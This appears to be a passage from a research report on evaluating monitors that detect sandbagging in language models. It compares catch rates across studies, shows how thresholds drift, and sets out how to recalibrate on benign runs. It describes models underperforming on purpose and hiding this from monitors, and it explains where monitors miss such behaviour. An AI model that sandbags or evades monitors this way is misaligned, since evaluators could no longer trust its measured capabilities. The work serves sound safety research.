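The blue team should set the monitor's threshold on separate benign runs before the first round, and the organisers should report the catch rate and false-positive rate for every round. The first round serves as a fixed test, and later rounds show how quickly the monitor's results get worse as the red team adapts. If the blue team may also improve its monitor between rounds, the organisers should say which team made the last change, because the final score will favour that team.

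After each round, evaluators need to confirm that the models still underperform. Hiding a plan can interfere with carrying it out, as it did for Li and Siegel's models, and the red team has not beaten the monitor if the catch rate fell because its models stopped sandbagging. The check has to use the same conditions as the detection test. Soopal and colleagues had eight further models that underperformed with the prompt used to validate them but not with the prompt used to test the detectors, so a low detection score on those models would not have shown that the detectors missed sandbagging.

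The organisers should also score every run with and without the trace. If the catch rate is the same both times, the monitor is finding its evidence in the answers, and the game hasn't tested trace monitoring.

#### Enough models

A monitor's errors can cluster by model, so the game needs many models as well as many runs. Organisers would need roughly 60 independently made sandbaggers to measure a model-level catch rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, and about 70 benign models to measure a false-positive rate of 5% to within 5 points. Phase one allowed 32 person-hours per model. At that pace, a human blue team would need more than 4,000 hours to examine all 130 models.

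An automated monitor could read the models' transcripts far faster, and it could be tested again because it would not remember the answers. But the people who write its prompt would remember them, so each new round would need models they have not seen.

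## Why catch rates rarely carry over to another setup

A monitor that does well on one set of models may do much worse on another. Published catch rates are little help in predicting how much worse, because each comes from a different setup.

| Study | Source of sandbagging | Task | What the monitor read | False-positive setting | Denominator | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Siegel, monitor-unaware | Instruction | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | Question and whole response | Fixed cut-off; under 1% for nine of ten models | Successful sandbagging | 94–98% |
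| Li and Siegel, monitor-aware | Instruction to sandbag and hide it | Same | Same | Same | Successful sandbagging | 64–84% |
| METR (MALT) | Instruction, one model | Software and research tasks for agents | Transcript in chunks, with edited trace | Threshold set for 5% | Attempts | 78% (best monitor) |
| METR (SHUSHCAST) | Hidden side task as a stand-in | Mostly software tasks for agents | Main task and transcript, with GPT-5's raw trace | Threshold set for 5%, separately for each agent and monitor | Completed side tasks | 80% (average of monitors) |
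| Anthropic | Instruction | Machine-learning tasks for agents | Transcript without the private reasoning | Low rates, such as 5% | Runs with reduced performance | Low |
| Taylor and colleagues | Training | Capability tests | Transcripts and the models themselves | At most 50% credence for each benign model | Sandbagging models | 1 of 2 in each phase |

No two rows measure the same quantity, so the closeness of METR's 78% and 80% doesn't show that the two experiments agree. The 78% is the best monitor's catch rate on one model's attempts to underperform, including failed ones. The 80% is an average over strong and weak monitors, on side tasks that a different model completed.

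Li and Siegel's two rows are the most alike, differing only in what the prompt told the models about the monitor, yet their ranges don't overlap. The ranges leave out two results in Li and Siegel's chart. The monitor caught only 53% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's successes in the monitor-unaware condition and 89% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's in the monitor-aware condition.

### A different kind of sandbagging

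If models start to underperform in a new way, the catch rate changes, but the false-positive rate stays the same as long as the benign runs and the threshold do.

Some kinds of sandbagging may give the monitor very little to notice. In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*, agents working on realistic machine-learning tasks could lower their performance to a specified target. Such an agent may submit a program that works but is mediocre, so the monitor has no wrong answer to question. Mahran argues that if a model imitated a weaker one perfectly, no evaluator could detect the sandbagging from its behaviour.

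*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* directly measures how well monitors transfer, though for scheming in general and not for sandbagging. It tuned monitors on generated examples of sabotage, then tested them on other data. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.993 on the tuning data and 0.939 on a test set of blatant reward hacking in software tasks.

The drop could mean a large loss in catch rate, even though it looks small. If the scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, the monitor would catch about 97% of the scheming runs in the tuning data at a 5% false-positive rate, and about 71% in the test set. At a 1% false-positive rate, the catch rate would fall from about 87% to 44%. Part of the drop probably comes from the tuning itself, because the researchers chose the combination of prompt and model that did best on the tuning data.

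### Different honest errors

*Misalignment classifiers* points out that intent depends on more than the transcript, so the same text may be an honest error from a weak model and sandbagging from a strong one. A monitor that reads only the text has to judge both cases the same way, so it will either wrongly flag the weak model's error or miss the strong model's sandbagging.

A change in the models under test can change the false-positive rate even if the monitor stays the same. For example, ordinary mistakes by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised Li and Siegel's false-positive rate on hazardous knowledge to about 4%. Yang and colleagues tested trace monitors on other kinds of misbehaviour and found them systematically over-sensitive, often flagging benign reasoning. An evaluator would not have expected this from Li and Siegel's results alone.

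Honest errors can also distort the catch rate when researchers count them as sandbagging. The 53% catch rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is probably an example. Li and Siegel's published percentages imply that, out of 400 questions, the model went from right to wrong on about 100 when told to sandbag, and from wrong to right on about 45. The wrong-to-right changes suggest that about 45 of the 100 answers counted as successful sandbagging were honest errors.

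The monitor approved 47% of those successes. It may therefore have caught almost all the real sandbagging and correctly approved the honest errors, though the figures aren't enough to confirm this. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation gives about 19 improvements compared with 292 successes, so honest errors could account for only about 7% of the successes. Much of the difference in catch rates between the two models may come from how well each knew the material.

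### Scores that drift under a fixed threshold

An evaluator who takes a threshold from a published study assumes that benign runs will get similar scores in the new setting. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above their average, where it flags 5% of benign runs. If the new tasks raise benign scores by half a standard deviation, the same threshold is only 1.14 standard deviations above the new average and flags about 12.6% of benign runs instead of 5%.

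How the catch rate changes depends on whether the scores of sandbagged runs also rise. The table is based on a monitor that catches 78% of sandbagged runs at a 5% false-positive rate, and on the assumption that both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Change | Threshold | False-positive rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 5% | 78% |
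| All scores rise by half a standard deviation | Original | 12.6% | 90% |
| All scores rise by half a standard deviation | Reset | 5% | 78% |
| Only benign scores rise | Original | 12.6% | 78% |
| Only benign scores rise | Reset | 5% | 61% |

In the second row, the monitor tells the two groups apart exactly as well as before. Its catch rate rose only because the evaluator unintentionally lowered the threshold. In the last row, the monitor is worse at telling the groups apart, which could happen if honest mistakes on the new tasks look more deliberate while the sandbagging looks the same.

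Scores can also drift downwards. If all of them fell by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate would drop to 1.6% and the catch rate to 61%. An evaluator who checked only the false-positive rate would think the monitor had improved.

Strict thresholds are more sensitive to drift in relative terms. The same half-deviation rise in benign scores would take a false-positive rate of 1% to 3.4%, more than tripling it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 4% is roughly what would result if a model's honest answers scored 0.6 standard deviations more suspiciously than those of a model with a rate of 1%. (This is only a rough comparison, because Li and Siegel's scores clumped at a few values.)

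### Harder questions

Task difficulty can change both rates, because models make more honest errors on a harder test and may sandbag differently. Li and Siegel tested this by replacing the hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP with ProtocolQA, a harder set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Accuracy in the control condition was at most 59%.

Only two of the models Li and Siegel tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could sandbag covertly on ProtocolQA. When told about the monitor, models most often stopped sandbagging and gave the correct answer. Li and Siegel suggest that monitoring may therefore be more effective on harder tasks.

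Their charts complicate that conclusion. The chart for ProtocolQA names GPT-5 as the monitor, so the fair comparison is with their GPT-5 results on WMDP. These are the catch rates that the two charts imply:

| Model | WMDP, unaware | WMDP, aware | ProtocolQA, unaware | ProtocolQA, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 95% | 46% | 88% | 31% |
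| GPT-4o | 96% | 56% | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97% | 77% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 55% | 73% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 97% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 61% | 88% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 68% | 67% | 8% |

In the monitor-unaware condition, the catch rate was 7 to 36 percentage points lower on ProtocolQA for every model. In the monitor-aware condition, it was 60 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4 but 17 points higher for GPT-4.1. The monitor and the models were the same throughout, so changing the questions was enough to produce these differences.

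These results are compatible with Li and Siegel's conclusion because the denominators differ. Less sandbagging succeeded on ProtocolQA, so the test score was better protected, but the monitor missed a larger share of the sandbagging that did succeed.

Honest errors probably account for part of that larger share. In the earlier example of a model that knew 160 of 400 answers and guessed the rest, a perfect monitor would appear to miss 26% of successes. That model's baseline accuracy would be 55%, close to the best on ProtocolQA. The monitor-unaware catch rates, mostly between 62% and 88%, could therefore result largely from the labelling. Claude Sonnet 4's 8% is harder to explain this way, although the number of successes was small. If the monitor caught 1 of 12, for example, the true catch rate could be as high as about 35%.

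*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found on harmless tasks such as medical diagnosis that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. This is a reason to doubt some researchers' expectation that harder tasks are easier to monitor when a model can't do them without reasoning in writing.

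Task length has not reliably predicted catch rates either. In SHUSHCAST, METR found no convincing link between how long the main or side task would take a person and how easily monitors caught the agent. With only six main tasks and nine side tasks, METR could have missed a real link.

### A different view, prompt or opponent

Changing what the monitor reads, or its instructions, can change the scores of both benign and sandbagged runs, which can shift both the false positive rate and the catch rate. This is why METR set separate thresholds for GPT-5 with visible reasoning and with hidden reasoning.

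Even a small addition to a monitor's prompt effectively makes it a new monitor. Li and Siegel deliberately didn't tell their monitor which subjects the models would sandbag on, because an evaluator often wouldn't know. Their catch rates may therefore not hold for a monitor that has this information.

The catch rate also depends on who reads the transcript. Anthropic's monitors had a low catch rate, but Anthropic thought that humans would notice the sandbagging it observed. That rate applies to those monitors with those prompts, and would be a poor estimate of how much sandbagging a careful human reviewer would catch.

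An opponent who adapts mainly lowers the catch rate. The false-positive rate changes only if the opponent also alters the benign runs, as the red team did with its decoys in the auditing game, or if the evaluator moves the threshold in response.

METR's 80% catch rate was measured mostly against agents that made little effort to hide. Only a small minority of SHUSHCAST runs contain an interesting attempt to disguise the side task, and METR says it is unclear whether its results would hold for agents that used reasonable strategies more consistently.

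### Whether comparisons carry over better than rates

Someone choosing a monitor may not need an exact catch rate. It would be enough to know that monitor A beats monitor B in every setup, or that seeing the trace always helps. There is good reason to expect such consistency, since a change of task that makes sandbagging harder to spot may affect every monitor similarly.

The best evidence is for access to the reasoning trace, which improved detection in both MALT and SHUSHCAST. In SHUSHCAST, though, it helped much less against Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against GPT-5. When METR looked only at SHUSHCAST runs that every monitor could process, all the monitors caught agents with visible reasoning more easily, although the mix of runs still differed.

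The direction of the effect carried over, but its size didn't. Both experiments also come from METR, and the result isn't confirmed by Li and Siegel or by Anthropic, neither of which published a comparison with and without the trace. The direction can reverse for other kinds of misbehaviour, since Howe and Carroll's small monitor approved some bad answers only after reading the reasoning behind them.

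The evidence that monitor rankings carry over is weaker. GPT-5 was the best monitor in MALT and did well in SHUSHCAST, but it had no clear advantage over GPT-4.1-mini in Li and Siegel's test. The other rows of the table share too few monitors for a useful comparison.

The ranking of two monitors can also depend on the threshold. Suppose monitor A scores 55% of sandbagged runs above every benign run and can't distinguish the rest from benign ones. It catches about 57% of sandbagged runs at a 5% false-positive rate and 55% at 1%. Monitor B, whose scores follow two normal distributions with an AUROC of 0.91, catches 60% at 5% but only 33% at 1%. B is therefore slightly better in a small evaluation where staff can review the false alarms from a 5% rate, but much worse in a large one that needs a 1% rate to keep review manageable.

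Li and Siegel's charts also show no sign that the models hardest to catch on one set of questions are the hardest to catch on another. The eight models' monitor-aware catch rates on WMDP and ProtocolQA have a rank correlation of 0.02, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Claude Sonnet 4 was the third-easiest model to catch on WMDP and the hardest on ProtocolQA. With only eight models and noisy rates, though, a fairly strong relationship could still exist.

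Telling models about the monitor had a more consistent effect, reducing the catch rate for seven of the eight models on each set of questions. The reductions ranged from less than one to 58 percentage points, so an evaluator could reasonably expect awareness of the monitor to make detection harder but could not predict by how much.

### What a report has to state

To reuse a catch rate, a reader has to know how the researchers produced both the sandbagged and the benign runs. Ambiguities in several of the studies show why these details matter.

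| Detail to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Which models sandbagged, and what led them to | MALT's 78% covers one model under METR's prompts |
| The labelling rule and the number of sandbagged runs | Honest errors may explain most of the monitor's apparent misses on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| The denominator | Li and Siegel's text calls the ProtocolQA miss rates false-positive rates |
| Exactly what the monitor read | "Visible reasoning" in SHUSHCAST means a raw trace for one agent and a summary for another |
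| The monitor's version, reasoning effort and full prompt | Li and Siegel refined their prompt on GPT-4.1-mini and reused it unchanged for GPT-5 |
| The threshold, and the false-positive rate for each model | One cut-off gave under 1% for some models and about 4% for another |
| The treatment of refusals and failed monitor calls | METR counted overlong transcripts as passes in some SHUSHCAST results and excluded them from others |
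| What the sandbagging model knew about the monitor | Awareness lowered the catch rate for most of Li and Siegel's models |

Researchers could make their results much more useful by publishing each run's monitor score, label, model and task instead of only a single catch rate. Readers could then work out the catch rate at any threshold, leave out models unlike their own, or give more weight to the kinds of sandbagging they consider likely.

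Scores would also make it easier to find errors like the one that doubled the apparent benefit of GPT-5's trace in SHUSHCAST until METR corrected it.

### Recalibrating on local benign runs

An evaluator who wants to use a published monitor should first set a new threshold on benign runs from the new setting. These runs should match the real test as closely as possible in model, task and length, and should include plenty of honest failures. For example, *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* used Claude Opus 4.5, which had also produced the misbehaving runs, to generate 550 benign runs on the same 116 tasks. It matched how often each task appeared in the two sets, so that a monitor could not gain by recognising the task.

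The evaluator then runs the monitor on benign runs, using the same prompt and view as the real test, and sets the score threshold so that the monitor flags the desired share of them. The evaluator needs a second set of benign runs to check that threshold.

Thresholds set from small samples are unreliable. METR set each SHUSHCAST threshold from a limited number of benign runs and points out that, even with 120 runs, only about six determine a 5% threshold. The true false-positive rate could then easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%. With 550 independent runs, the range narrows to roughly 3% to 7%, though repeated runs of the same task would widen it again. When METR left the choice of threshold out of its error calculation, the confidence intervals for its detection results were at most about 10 percentage points wide. Including it widened some intervals to about 50 points, so in those cases most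 of the uncertainty came from the threshold.

The evaluator also has to be confident that the benign runs are benign, which is difficult when the model under test might be sandbagging. Using a trusted model of similar ability avoids this problem, but its honest mistakes may look different from the suspect model's. Using the suspect model on harmless subjects keeps its style but changes the questions. It therefore makes sense to try both and see whether they lead to similar thresholds.

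If the benign set contains some sandbagging, the threshold will be too lenient. Suppose 3% of the supposedly benign runs are sandbagged, and the monitor is the one that catches 78% at a 5% false-positive rate. If scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 5% of the whole set would flag only about 3% of the honest runs, and the catch rate would fall to about 70%. The evaluator would see nothing wrong, because the flag rate would still be the intended 5%.

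Recalibrating on benign runs restores the intended false-positive rate but does not measure the new catch rate. For that, the evaluator also needs sandbagged runs from the new setting. They could, for example, instruct the same model to underperform on the same tasks and compare its answers with those from repeated baseline runs. A hundred sandbagged runs would measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. The result would still apply only to instructed sandbagging, but it would reflect the honest errors, task difficulty and threshold in the evaluator's own setting.
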